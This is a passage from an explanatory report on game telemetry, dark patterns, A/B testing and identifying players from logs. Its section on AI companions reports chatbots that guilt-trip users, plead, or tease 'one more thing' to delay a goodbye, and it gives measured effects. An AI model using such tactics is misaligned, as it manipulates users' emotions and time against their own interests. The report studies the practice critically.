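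The spread of social media posts can be harder to predict further ahead. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), models that had observed a post's first three hours predicted almost perfectly how widely it would spread over the next four, but their accuracy had fallen steeply by 24 hours. Training on behavioral data can also help less in unfamiliar domains. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), a model trained on such data beat the best general language model by about 10 percentage points in familiar domains but only 2 in unfamiliar ones.

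The most important gap in the skeptics' argument is that steering does not require long forecasts. The Fragile Families teams had to predict six years ahead without seeing what happened to each family in between, but a company running a video feed can correct its choices after every video. It can make a poor guess about Mira at 7:02, see her swipe away, and try something else at 7:03.

### Whether advertising works as sold

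Other skeptics distrust the companies' own accounts of their power. Tim Hwang, a writer and former Google employee, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that the market for automated online advertising resembles the market for mortgage securities before 2008. Buyers can't easily see what they are getting. People ignore or block many ads, and fraudulent software generates some of the "views", yet advertisers pay as if targeting works. On this view, Google's revenue, which Zuboff treats as a sign of predictive power, may partly reflect advertisers' mistakes.

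Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, replied to Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks she takes the industry's sales pitch too seriously. He argues that much of what looks like control over minds can be explained more simply by companies finding people who already want something, lying to people, or dominating a market so thoroughly that people have few alternatives. He accepts that some techniques do exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects them to lose force as people get used to them. He sees monopoly as the main danger and wants governments to break up the largest companies.

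These arguments weaken the evidence from revenue and executives' boasts, but they do less damage to claims about what happens inside an app. An advertiser buys a brief appearance on someone else's page and often can't tell whether it caused a sale. A game studio controls the whole screen and can run A/B tests on its own players, so it has much less need to trust a seller's claims. Doctorow's point about habituation still applies inside an app, but a company that keeps testing can replace a technique when it stops working.

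### People who would have acted anyway

Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University list "taking credit for what was going to happen anyway" among the field's basic errors. Targeting makes this error easy because likely buyers often need no persuading, just like the customers in the retention test who would have stayed anyway. The buyers' purchases still make the campaign look successful.

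*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports an experiment in which eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name. Of the traffic lost from those ads, 99.5 percent came back through free search results. Those people had already been looking for eBay. In a wider test of other search terms, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers whose purchases hardly changed.

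That last result also limits the objection. Separating the customers whom ads could influence from those who would have come anyway required purchase records. A company that uses randomized tests to train a model to predict uplift can stop paying to advertise to the second group. The objection is therefore weak against companies that measure influence directly, though it remains strong against those that confuse prediction with influence.

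Skeptics may still reply that the measured effects are usually small, which is reassuring for any one person. But if a company with a billion users changes the behavior of one user in a thousand, it has affected a million people. The company can also detect an effect that small. If 10 percent of users normally take some action and an A/B test puts 10 million people in each group, an increase of 0.1 percentage points is about seven times the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation.

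A company could shift a population's habits without knowing which individuals will respond, and while having little influence over any one person. Insurers are in a similar position with lifespans. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* reports that average lifespans differ by roughly three years between educational or income groups, while ages at death within any one group spread over more than 25 years. An insurer can profit from the difference in averages without being able to predict when any one person will die.

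### Logs that serve players

Many developers and researchers see telemetry mainly as a way to make games better and to learn about people. Fair matchmaking is the clearest example. The Elo system, originally designed for chess, gives each player a rating and predicts the result of a match from the difference:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, while a player rated 200 points above her opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. After the match, the system raises her rating if she did better than expected and lowers it if she did worse. Online games use more elaborate versions that can handle teams and uncertainty about new players, but all of them need a record of past results to keep beginners from regularly facing experts.

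Detecting cheaters also depends on logs. A program that aims a gun for its user may produce reaction times that are too short or too regular for a human. Narayanan and Salganik suggest that inferring the cause of recorded behavior, as a detector does here, tends to be easier than forecasting. But it can still produce many errors at scale. If 1 percent of a million players cheat, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but flags 1 percent of honest players, it will flag 9,000 cheaters and 9,900 honest players. A studio therefore needs further evidence before it bans anyone.

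*Using games to understand the mind* (2024), by Allen, Brändle and colleagues, makes the scientific case for using games in research. Traditional laboratory tasks are simple and often dull, and their participants tend to be few and similar to one another. The paper argues that games let scientists study planning, learning and exploration in richer situations, with large numbers of people who want to take part. For example, Coutrot and colleagues (2022) used *Sea Hero Quest*, a mobile game made for research on navigation and dementia, to test 397,162 people in 38 countries. They found that people who had grown up outside cities were, on average, better navigators.

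These benefits are real, but they don't show that the logs are harmless. A studio that can rate players accurately enough to arrange even matches can also give a frustrated player an easy win when she seems about to quit. The scientific argument is also in tension with the skeptics' other claims. If play reveals how people plan, learn and explore, then game logs contain more than a list of clicks, and a company could use that knowledge as well as a psychologist could. Who benefits depends partly on access. *Sea Hero Quest* players contributed to a study with public results, whereas most commercial telemetry stays with companies that have no obligation to publish what they learn.

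## The case that interface design matters more than personal data

A company can influence people it knows nothing about, because it sets the rules, prices, timers and defaults they all face. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Chile's consumer protection agency, SERNAC, tested the effect of defaults by showing more than 70,000 people different versions of a banner asking permission to track them with cookies. The share who refused was 86 percentage points higher when refusal was the default than when acceptance was, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a book chapter by the designer Harry Brignull.

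Price lists can have a similar effect. The chapter also describes a test by the economist Dan Ariely, who asked students to choose a subscription to *The Economist*. When the options were web access for $59 or print and web for $125, 32 of 100 students chose print and web. Another 100 students also saw a print-only subscription for $125. None picked it, but it made the combined offer look like a bargain, and 84 chose the combined offer.

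Neither design required knowing anything about the people who saw it. On this view, the fantasy game's shop would sell Mira about as much if the studio had never looked at her log.

### Dark patterns in games

Brignull coined the term "dark pattern", and Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013) applied it to games in *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*. They define a dark game design pattern as one that a game's creator intentionally uses to cause players negative experiences that are "against their best interests and likely to happen without their consent". Dupont and Malliet (2021) explain that the patterns fall into three groups, depending on whether they exploit players' time, money or social relationships.

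"Playing by appointment" exploits time. For example, a crop ripens at eight in the evening and withers by midnight, so the player has to return between those hours. "Pay to skip" exploits money. The game might make a building take 12 hours to finish, then sell the option to finish it at once. A "social pyramid scheme" exploits friendships by rewarding a player for each friend she recruits and then making those friends the same offer.

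The definition can be hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a designer intended, and some players enjoy repetitive tasks or like having a fixed time to meet their friends online. Zagal and his co-authors said their goal was not to criticize creators. A definition based on effects, such as whether people make choices they would reject if well informed, doesn't require proof of intent and also covers designs that cause harm nobody intended.

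### Loot boxes, virtual currencies and streaks

A loot box is a package of random virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. Suppose Mira wants a rare dragon, and each box has a 1 percent chance of containing it. The chance that she still has no dragon after n boxes is 0.99^n. On average she would need 100 boxes, but there is a 37 percent chance that 100 will not be enough. To have a 90 percent chance of success, she would need to be ready to buy 230.

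Some players who want the dragon will therefore spend several times as much as others through bad luck, and the studio does not have to identify them in advance. Many games guarantee the item after a set number of failures. This caps the cost, but it also gives a player who is close to that number a reason to keep paying. *Level Up or Game Over* (Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier research linked loot boxes to problem gambling. The link alone does not show whether the boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

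Layered currencies make the cost harder to see. Mira pays $9.99 for 1,000 gems, exchanges gems for tickets at 20 gems each, and opens a box for 15 tickets. A box therefore costs 300 gems, or about $3. The dragon costs about $300 on average, a figure that appears nowhere in the shop. After three boxes she has 100 gems left, which is too few for another box but makes the next bundle feel partly paid for.

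More than 7,500 people answered a European Commission consultation, and over 70 percent supported showing in-game prices in real money and giving clearer information about the chances of winning, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so the figure may not represent players in general. US regulators have already penalized HoYoverse over loot boxes and Epic Games over its purchase screens.

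A daily streak rewards a player for returning every day. Kinn, writing for the website Cyberwise, describes reward systems that grow with each visit and shrink or start again when a player misses a day. Suppose Mira gets 10 gems on the first day, a little more each day after that, and a free loot box on the seventh, but has to start over if she misses a day. Skipping day 2 would delay the box by two days, while skipping day 7 would delay it by a week. A day off therefore sets her back further the longer she has kept the streak going.

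To run a streak, the game has to store how many days in a row Mira has played, but it doesn't need a model of her.

### How common these designs are

Niknejad and colleagues studied ratings from DarkPattern.games, a website where users mark whether a mobile game contains each dark pattern on a list. The site uses the categories of time, money and social relationships, and adds a psychological category for tricks that exploit biases. In June 2024 it listed 52,111 games, and 1,496 of them had at least one rating. Users had reported dark patterns in all but 161 (10.8 percent) of the rated games.

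This doesn't mean that almost 90 percent of all mobile games contain dark patterns, because users chose which games to rate, and some probably came to the site to complain. The paper's total of 85,388 "instances" also appears to count users' votes, since games that the site classes as "dark" average 31 monetary instances each, although no category on the site contains more than 12 patterns.

Users can also miss dark patterns, which would make the ratings too favorable. Niknejad and colleagues cite a study in which Di Geronimo and co-authors examined 240 apps themselves and found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of them. Most participants in that study failed to spot the patterns.

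Of the games the site classes as dark, 97 percent were free to download, compared with 53 percent of those it classes as "healthy". A studio that gives its game away has to earn money from purchases or advertisements after the player installs it, so it has more reason to use timers and confusing prices.

In *Designing for monetization*, Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez-García and Bonales-Daimiel (2026) instead selected games by revenue, examining nine of the highest-grossing free-to-play games of 2024 for patterns involving time, money and social relationships. Their approach doesn't depend on players' complaints, but nine very successful games cannot show how common the patterns are in other games.

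### Experiments with sign-up offers

The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work. They told Americans taking an online survey that they had been signed up for identity theft protection, which would be free for six months and then billed monthly unless they opted out. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a plain version of the offer, a mild dark pattern that put some pressure on them to accept, or an aggressive one that made refusing take more work. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

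| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, if people who quit the survey count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Even by the more cautious count, the increase was 14 percentage points for the mild version and 26 for the aggressive one. The gap between 42 and 37 percent implies that roughly one in eight people who got the aggressive version quit the survey. A company that used the aggressive version would make more sales but lose some customers.

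Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, doubt that the participants believed they would have to pay, since the price made little or no difference to their choices. In their own experiment, 2,500 people in Britain reviewed the website of an invented investment product called BeanStocks. Each person then got an offer to invest at least £10. Some saw a plain offer, and others saw one with a faint gray "reject" button, wording that shamed people for refusing, or a refusal process that took more effort. Anyone who accepted had to go through a realistic payment page.

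The dark patterns made people more likely to accept, but the payment page weakened the effect. This suggests that when people have to enter their card details, sign-up rates overstate how much money dark patterns bring in. Many players have already stored those details with an app store, so they can often buy something in a game with a tap or two.

Details of a screen's layout can strongly affect what users choose. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw. In preliminary results, hiding the other options behind an extra click raised consent most, while changing only the visual style had smaller effects. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a banner is manipulative.

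### AI companions that resist a goodbye

Software that talks can also use emotional appeals. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user by exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people classified them.

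In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none. The audit doesn't show that the companies wrote or approved these replies. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters that users create, so a clingy reply might come from the role a user wrote.

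De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on real people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion sent one of six fixed replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

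| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

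According to the paper's summary, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing afterward. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds and drew about three more messages.

Enjoyment did not seem to be the reason people stayed. The hint worked by arousing curiosity, while some of the other replies provoked angry answers. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite to the chatbot. The participants were also paid and had said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so people with a real reason to leave might be harder to delay.

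The replies contained nothing about the person receiving them, and the app only had to detect a goodbye. A follow-up experiment found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance. Between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of the real conversations that the researchers examined included a goodbye, and the share was higher in long conversations.

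### How A/B tests can select a manipulative screen

The main reply to the design-first view is that companies use telemetry to choose their designs. Someone has to think of a hint like the one in the farewell study, but a company with enough users can test dozens of ideas and use the logs to find which works best.

Suppose a studio tests four versions of the screen that sells a starter pack. Its employees proposed each version for ordinary reasons. One employee, for instance, moved the option to decline to a second screen to make the first less crowded. The numbers in this example are invented.

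| Version | Buyers per 1,000 players | Buyers still glad a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 30 | 27 |
| Clearer picture of the pack | 33 | 30 |
| "No thanks" in small gray letters | 36 | 26 |
| Refusal on a second screen | 40 | 25 |

If the test counts only purchases, the studio keeps the last version, even though it has the fewest satisfied buyers. The next tests start from that screen, and other small changes can add to its effect. If 20 successive changes each raise the purchase rate by 5 percent, the rate grows by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.7, even if nobody ever proposed a manipulative shop.

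The studio can do this without profiling anyone. It needs only the number of players who saw each version and the number who bought, and it could delete every individual record afterward. But it needs about 14,000 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 30 to 36 buyers per 1,000. A popular game might reach that number in a day, while a small studio might wait months. Once a large studio has found a screen that works, a small one can copy it without any data.

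Governments use the same method for purposes most people would welcome. Deceptive Patterns reports a British test with more than a million visitors who had just renewed their vehicle tax online. Officials compared eight versions of a page inviting them to join the organ donor register. The best version asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, and raised the registration rate from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. Brignull warns that a business is "very likely" to adopt the design that proves most profitable in such a test, with little further discussion. He works in the industry and is well placed to judge, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

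A test of effectiveness cannot distinguish a helpful design from a harmful one. *The transaction test*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, shows this with an experiment. The researchers told each participant how much data protection was worth to them, then offered a choice between a package with it and a cheaper one without it. Participants earned the value of the package they chose minus its price. The package with protection was always the right choice, because the discount for giving up protection was smaller than the protection's value.

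On a plain screen, 36 percent of people chose the worse package. Emotional wording and a colored button raised that share by 18 percentage points when they promoted the worse package, and lowered it by 15 points when they promoted the better one. The two designs changed behavior by similar amounts, so both would have looked successful in an ordinary A/B test.

Measuring results over a longer period may remove the crude tricks but keep the ones that users do not resent. A companion app optimized only for messages sent after a goodbye would use any of the manipulative replies over a plain farewell. If it were also optimized to reduce the number of users who later quit, it would probably drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, which made people much more inclined to leave for good. It would probably keep the hint that there was one more thing to say, because people who read it were no more inclined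 to quit than those who read a plain reply.

### The same trick with and without personal data

Bogliacino and colleagues came close to testing the same dark pattern with and without personal data in an earlier experiment with 7,430 people in six European countries. Participants said how much data protection was worth to them, then chose between two entertainment packages, one of which shared their data in return for a discount. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value they had given, so choosing the discounted package contradicted their earlier answer.

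Among people who had time to think, 37.8 percent made that contradictory choice on a plain screen. An emotional message promising suggestions they would love added 6.0 percentage points. The same message with a picture matched to the person's gender and personality added 9.8 points. Extroverts saw friends watching television together, and introverts saw someone relaxing alone. Hiding the data-sharing information behind three dots added the most, 12.3 points, and involved no personalization.

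The 3.8-point gap between the two emotional versions was not statistically significant. The usual confidence interval runs from about −3 to +10 points, so the picture might have added nothing or more than the message itself. The version without personalization had no picture, so even a clear difference might have come from having any picture rather than a personalized one. The personal data came from a short questionnaire. A company with months of logs could choose the offer, the price and the timing, which might matter much more than the choice of photograph.

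The possible gain from personal data depends on how differently people react to the same design, and there would be none if everyone reacted the same way. Suppose a pushy screen adds four purchases per 100 players in one half of the player base, but loses two per 100 in the other half, who find it annoying. Showing it to everyone gains one purchase per 100 players overall. Showing it only to the first half gains two, so knowing which half each player belongs to doubles the gain.

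The evidence on such differences is mixed. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns. Zac and colleagues found that susceptibility was largely the same across income and education groups, and to some degree across ages, which suggests that a company would gain little by targeting people by those traits. But they also cite Stango and Zinman, who found that biases in decision-making vary more among highly educated people than between the most and least educated groups. Individuals may therefore differ a great deal in ways that age and income do not reveal. A record of how Mira responded to the last 50 offers might reveal some of those differences, but neither experiment tested such data.

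## What play logs reveal about the person playing

A few minutes of play can be enough to pick one person out of thousands, even when the log omits her name. Logs are much less reliable guides to a person's age, health or personality, and they contain little about how she feels. Identifying a player requires only that she consistently play differently from other people, but describing her also requires that those differences correspond to something about her outside the game.

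### Fingerprints in keystrokes and mouse movements

*PlayerEmbed* (Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to recognize players of DDNet, a free game in which people swing through obstacle courses on a grappling hook. The game's servers recorded each player's input 50 times a second. Each record held eight numbers: the direction key, the jump key, two mouse buttons, the cursor's angle and distance, and the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The researchers cut the recordings into 20-second stretches of 1,000 records each.

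The model turns each stretch of play into 128 numbers, which work like the coordinates of a point. Its first layers pick out combinations of inputs a tenth of a second long, such as a jump followed by a click. The next layer processes these patterns in order and keeps a running summary, which the last layers compress into the 128 numbers. During training, a program adjusts the model so that points from the same player move closer together and points from different players move apart. To identify the player in a new recording, the team averaged the points from each player's earlier recordings and chose the player whose average was most similar to the new point.

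| | 20 seconds of play | Two minutes of play |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 players used in training | 79.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 players never used in training | 62.1% | 87.9% |

These figures are balanced accuracies, which count every player equally, no matter how much they played. The two-minute figures come from averaging six fingerprints. For the new players, the model chose among all 2,000 people, so a random guess would have been right 0.05 percent of the time.

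The model still needs a sample of each new player's input for comparison, but nobody has to retrain it when someone joins, which matters for a popular game that gains players every day. The team also tried 151 summary statistics chosen by hand, such as how long players held each key. With two minutes of play from the 1,000 training players, the best method using these statistics was right only 39 percent of the time. Much of what distinguishes people therefore seems to be the order and timing of their actions, which summary statistics mostly leave out.

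Some of the fingerprint may come from software or equipment. When Schneider and colleagues mapped the players' fingerprints, four small groups stood apart, and each group's members used the same kind of modified game software. Two of the groups showed inhumanly precise input or a cursor that snapped into position, which pointed to cheating. This is useful for catching cheaters, but it means a player might become harder to recognize after changing her settings or buying a new mouse. The study also used the most active players, and even the least active of them had left almost 18 minutes of recordings.

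### Head and hand movements in virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets need to track the position and angle of the head and both hands to work, and they usually record these 60 to 144 times a second. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used such recordings from 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a game in which people slice approaching blocks in time to music. The recordings came from BeatLeader, an online leaderboard that publishes a player's movements with each score so that others can check the score.

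After training on five minutes of movement per person, the model identified the right player 94 percent of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73 percent of the time from 10 seconds. A random guess would be right about once in 55,000 tries. The researchers tested the model on separate play sessions, so it could not succeed just by learning where someone stood during one session. In groups of a few hundred people, fixed traits such as height can be enough to tell users apart. Among 55,000 people, too many are the same height, so the model also needed differences in how they moved.

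*Beat Saber* makes the comparison easier by showing many people the same blocks, but the method also works in other games. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports accuracy in identifying users above 80 percent in four commercial games, and about 98 percent in two of them, from movement combined with internet traffic. Traffic alone gave about 80 percent accuracy.

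Such percentages mean little without the number of candidates. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out that 50 percent accuracy is worthless with two candidates and extraordinary with 55,000. The studies of privacy protections they reviewed used between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61.

A player who wants to be anonymous may change her username and avatar, but the new avatar still moves the way she does. Other players and the game's developer can record those movements. More than 100,000 people have already put their own recordings online, according to *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026). Ibragimov and colleagues describe how a thief who had stolen one account's password could use movement to find the same person's other accounts, then try the password on those.

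In the DDNet and *Beat Saber* experiments, the right person was always among the candidates. The thief would have a harder task outside the laboratory, where that person might be missing. For example, if a system wrongly accepted one stranger in every 10,000 comparisons, searching 55,000 accounts for someone who had none of them would produce five or six false matches on average. Play data can greatly narrow a search, but a match from a large pool needs supporting evidence.

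### Recognizing a chess player and predicting her next move

A model can identify chess players from their decisions alone, without data on mouse movements or body measurements. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was given 100 games by an unknown player on the website Lichess, along with 100 other games by each of 2,844 candidates. The model named the right player 98 percent of the time.

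Much of that success came from habit, since many people memorize a few openings and play them repeatedly. Simply comparing players' first five moves identified the right player 93 percent of the time. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the accuracy of this simple method fell to about 24 percent, but their model was still right 86 percent of the time. With 41,184 candidates, the model was right 54 percent of the time. It had more trouble telling top players apart, identifying the right one 31 percent of the time among 2,157 candidates, perhaps because it had trained only on amateurs.

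Identification also depends on how much play is available. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), an earlier method identified players among 400 candidates with 98 percent accuracy from 100 complete games. With only the later moves of 10 games, its accuracy fell to 11 percent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also divided individual players' games by their first move and found that the two halves were, on average, as different as games by two separate people. Someone with a secret account could therefore make herself harder to find by using unfamiliar openings, though she would probably lose more often.

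Predicting what a known player will do is much harder. Researchers trained the chess program Maia to imitate people rather than to win. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players of similar strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that these versions chose the human's move 46 to 52 percent of the time. Adapting Maia to one person at first required about 5,000 of that person's games, or around 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players had played that many games.

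Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to imitate a player to about 20. Their system, Maia4All, starts from a model of how people at each skill level play. The researchers first train it further on players with long records, giving each player a set of numbers that represents their style. For a new player, the system finds the recorded players she most resembles and blends their numbers into a starting estimate. It then adjusts only that estimate to fit her games.

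Twenty games helped Maia4All identify a player much more than they helped it predict the player's next move. With 20 games from a new player, it predicted 53.2 percent of moves correctly, compared with 51.4 percent for the model based on skill alone. With 500 games, it reached 53.7 percent. Part of the same system could pick the right player out of 1,100 with 89 percent accuracy after 20 games, although it had trained on other games by these players.

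These results are consistent because small differences add up over many choices. Suppose two players repeatedly face the same choice, and one takes a risk 55 percent of the time while the other does so 45 percent. An observer who sees one choice can guess which player made it with 55 percent accuracy. After 800 choices, the first player will have taken the risk about 440 times and the second about 360, so the observer will guess correctly more than 99 percent of the time. But even an observer who is certain which player it is can predict the next choice with only 55 percent accuracy.

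Exact matches may be too strict a test of such models. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that they ignore the natural variability of human decisions, since the same person may choose different moves in the same position. Another measure, perplexity, is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the move the person actually made. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely moves. Twenty games reduced it from 4.5 to 4.3, so the personal record helped only a little by this measure too.

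Identifying players from their logs is often less useful to a game company than it seems, because the company already knows which account is playing. It is most useful for linking separate accounts or attaching a name to records published without one. Steering depends more on predicting how a particular person will respond, and Maia4All improved those predictions only slightly. But chess is a hard case because good players all want to win and have many reasonable moves, whereas shoppers in a game may differ more in what they want.

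### Age, health and other traits

Going from identifying people to inferring their traits is technically simple. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that researchers can often keep the same data and learning method and replace each player's identity in the training data with a label such as "male" or "female". There is much less evidence about inferring traits than about identifying people, though. Of the 62 papers in their review that tried to extract private information from movement, 49 studied recognizing people, eight studied demographic traits and eight studied health.

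In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) asked 1,006 *Beat Saber* players roughly 50 questions and tried to infer the answers from how the players moved. For each trait, they defined two groups, such as older and younger, and tested a model on equal numbers of players from each, so guessing would be right half the time. For each player, the model combined predictions from up to 100 recordings, using the first 7 to 17 seconds of each.

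| Trait, divided into two groups | People classified correctly | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 87% | 60 |
| Age | 78% | 60 |
| Marital status | 73% | 60 |
| Income | 69% | 80 |
| Sex | 63% | 100 |
| Any mental disability | 63% | 100 |
| Political orientation | 58% | 100 |

The model did better than chance on 41 of the 50 traits, far more than luck would produce, but its predictions about individuals were often wrong. It got the sex of 37 percent of people wrong, for example. From a single recording, it classified age correctly only 65 percent of the time, although a similar length of movement had been enough to identify one person among 55,000 with 73 percent accuracy.

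Several of these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. With 60 people, a measured accuracy of 78 percent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66 to 87 percent. For numerical traits such as height, Nair and colleagues usually left out people near the middle, who are the hardest to classify. They also suggest that the model may have inferred some traits indirectly. Older people are more likely to be married, so a model that can estimate age can predict marital status fairly well without detecting anything else.

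Rare traits are also a problem because a model can flag more people without the trait than with it, just as a cheating detector can flag more honest players than cheaters. If 100 of 1,000 players have a mental disability, and a model correctly classifies 63 percent of those with a disability and 63 percent of those without, only about one in six of the people it flags will have one. An advertiser might tolerate that error rate, but an insurer or employer could not defend it.

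### Personality and mental ability

Studies of personality usually report a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one quantity falls as the other rises). *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful benchmark. It followed 624 volunteers for 30 days and recorded their app use, calls, movement and other behavior. The median correlation between a model's predictions from this data and people's scores on five broad personality traits was 0.37.

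A simple formula converts this into a rate of misjudgment. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a prediction puts someone on the correct side of the average is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.37, a company that used the predictions to label people as more or less outgoing than average would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it flipped a coin. That could still be valuable to a company choosing between two advertisements for a million people, but it is a poor basis for a decision about any one of them.

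Claims about personality and games often rest on weaker evidence. *MentalGame* (Elyasi, VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh, 2026) describes earlier research that compared 275 measures of play with the personalities of only 44 people. Even if none of the measures were related to personality, about 14 would appear related to any given trait at the usual 5% significance threshold. A larger study, of 208 adults, found no evidence for the intuitive idea that people who choose supporting roles in competitive games are more agreeable.

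Elyasi and colleagues report that their own mobile game predicted suitability for software development with 94 percent accuracy. But they defined suitability mainly as a preference for "thinking" over "feeling" on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, along with traits such as managing time well. The result shows that the game can identify people who fit this definition, but not that those people will be good at the job.

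Mental abilities are more directly connected with play, because many games demand them. Kokkinakis and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* that better players of the team battle game *League of Legends* tended to score higher on a reasoning test. They suggested that commercial games could be used as rough tests of mental performance in whole populations.

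*Sea Hero Quest*, the navigation game made for dementia research, has provided some evidence about early signs of Alzheimer's risk. *Toward personalized cognitive diagnostics of at-genetic-risk Alzheimer's disease* (Coughlan et al., 2019) used records from 27,108 players to establish how people normally navigate at different ages, then tested a small group of healthy people in the laboratory. Those who carried a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease took less efficient routes through the game, although standard memory tests did not distinguish them from the others.

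The result suggests that play could reveal a problem before a person notices any symptoms. It isn't a diagnosis, because many people with the variant never develop the disease. Researchers would need to follow players for years to learn how well the game predicts dementia. The game was also built to measure navigation, and an ordinary commercial game might measure it much less accurately.

### Age checks and gambling harm

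Large platforms already use behavior to estimate age. In August 2025, YouTube began doing this for users in the United States, using signals such as their searches, the kinds of videos they watch and the age of their account. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar system for ChatGPT that also uses the times of day when someone is active. Both systems restrict users they classify as probably under 18, and an adult can remove the restrictions by proving their age.

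YouTube's announcement did not include an error rate, which makes the system hard to judge. If a platform with 100 million adult users wrongly classified just 2 percent of them as minors, two million adults would have to send in a document or a picture of their face to regain full access. The company could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but it would then miss more minors. An overall accuracy figure would not show this tradeoff, so outsiders need separate error rates for adults and minors, preferably with extra detail for people close to 18.

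Betting logs are better suited to detecting harm, because they record some of it directly. A gambling site logs the amount and time of every deposit and loss, and these records can show when someone returns the same night to win money back. *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (Murch et al., 2023) compared the account records of about 9,000 customers of a government-run gambling site with their answers to a standard questionnaire. Given two randomly chosen customers, one with signs of a gambling problem and one without, the study's model would give the first a higher risk score about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

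The model had an advantage because its records were close to the outcome itself, as past grades were to future grades in the study of Danish students. But a site has no record of what its customers lose elsewhere, and people may not answer a questionnaire about gambling honestly. The company could use a risk score to decide when to offer help or stop sending bonuses. But heavy losses can also indicate a profitable customer, and one British gambler took a bookmaker to court over its use of such data for marketing.

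### Whether habits carry over to another game

A pattern of play in one game may reflect the game's rules more than the person. Luo and colleagues note that a measure of cautious play might predict when someone avoids danger in that game without corresponding to any stable trait. The best way to check whether it does is to observe the same people in a game that rewards different behavior.

*Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 ranked matches of both *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics*. In *League*, players choose a character before the match and benefit from mastering a few. In *Teamfight Tactics*, they build a team from a partly random selection that changes throughout the match, so they benefit from adapting. The same company makes both games, so the researchers could track players through shared logins instead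 of relying on volunteers to report their accounts.

The study measured how flexible each person was. For *League*, it sorted the characters into 21 styles and calculated the share of a player's matches in each. It then took the average gap between the share of the favorite style, P, and each of the 21 shares, and subtracted it from 1. Because the shares add up to 1, the calculation simplifies to:

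flexibility = 1 + 1/21 − P

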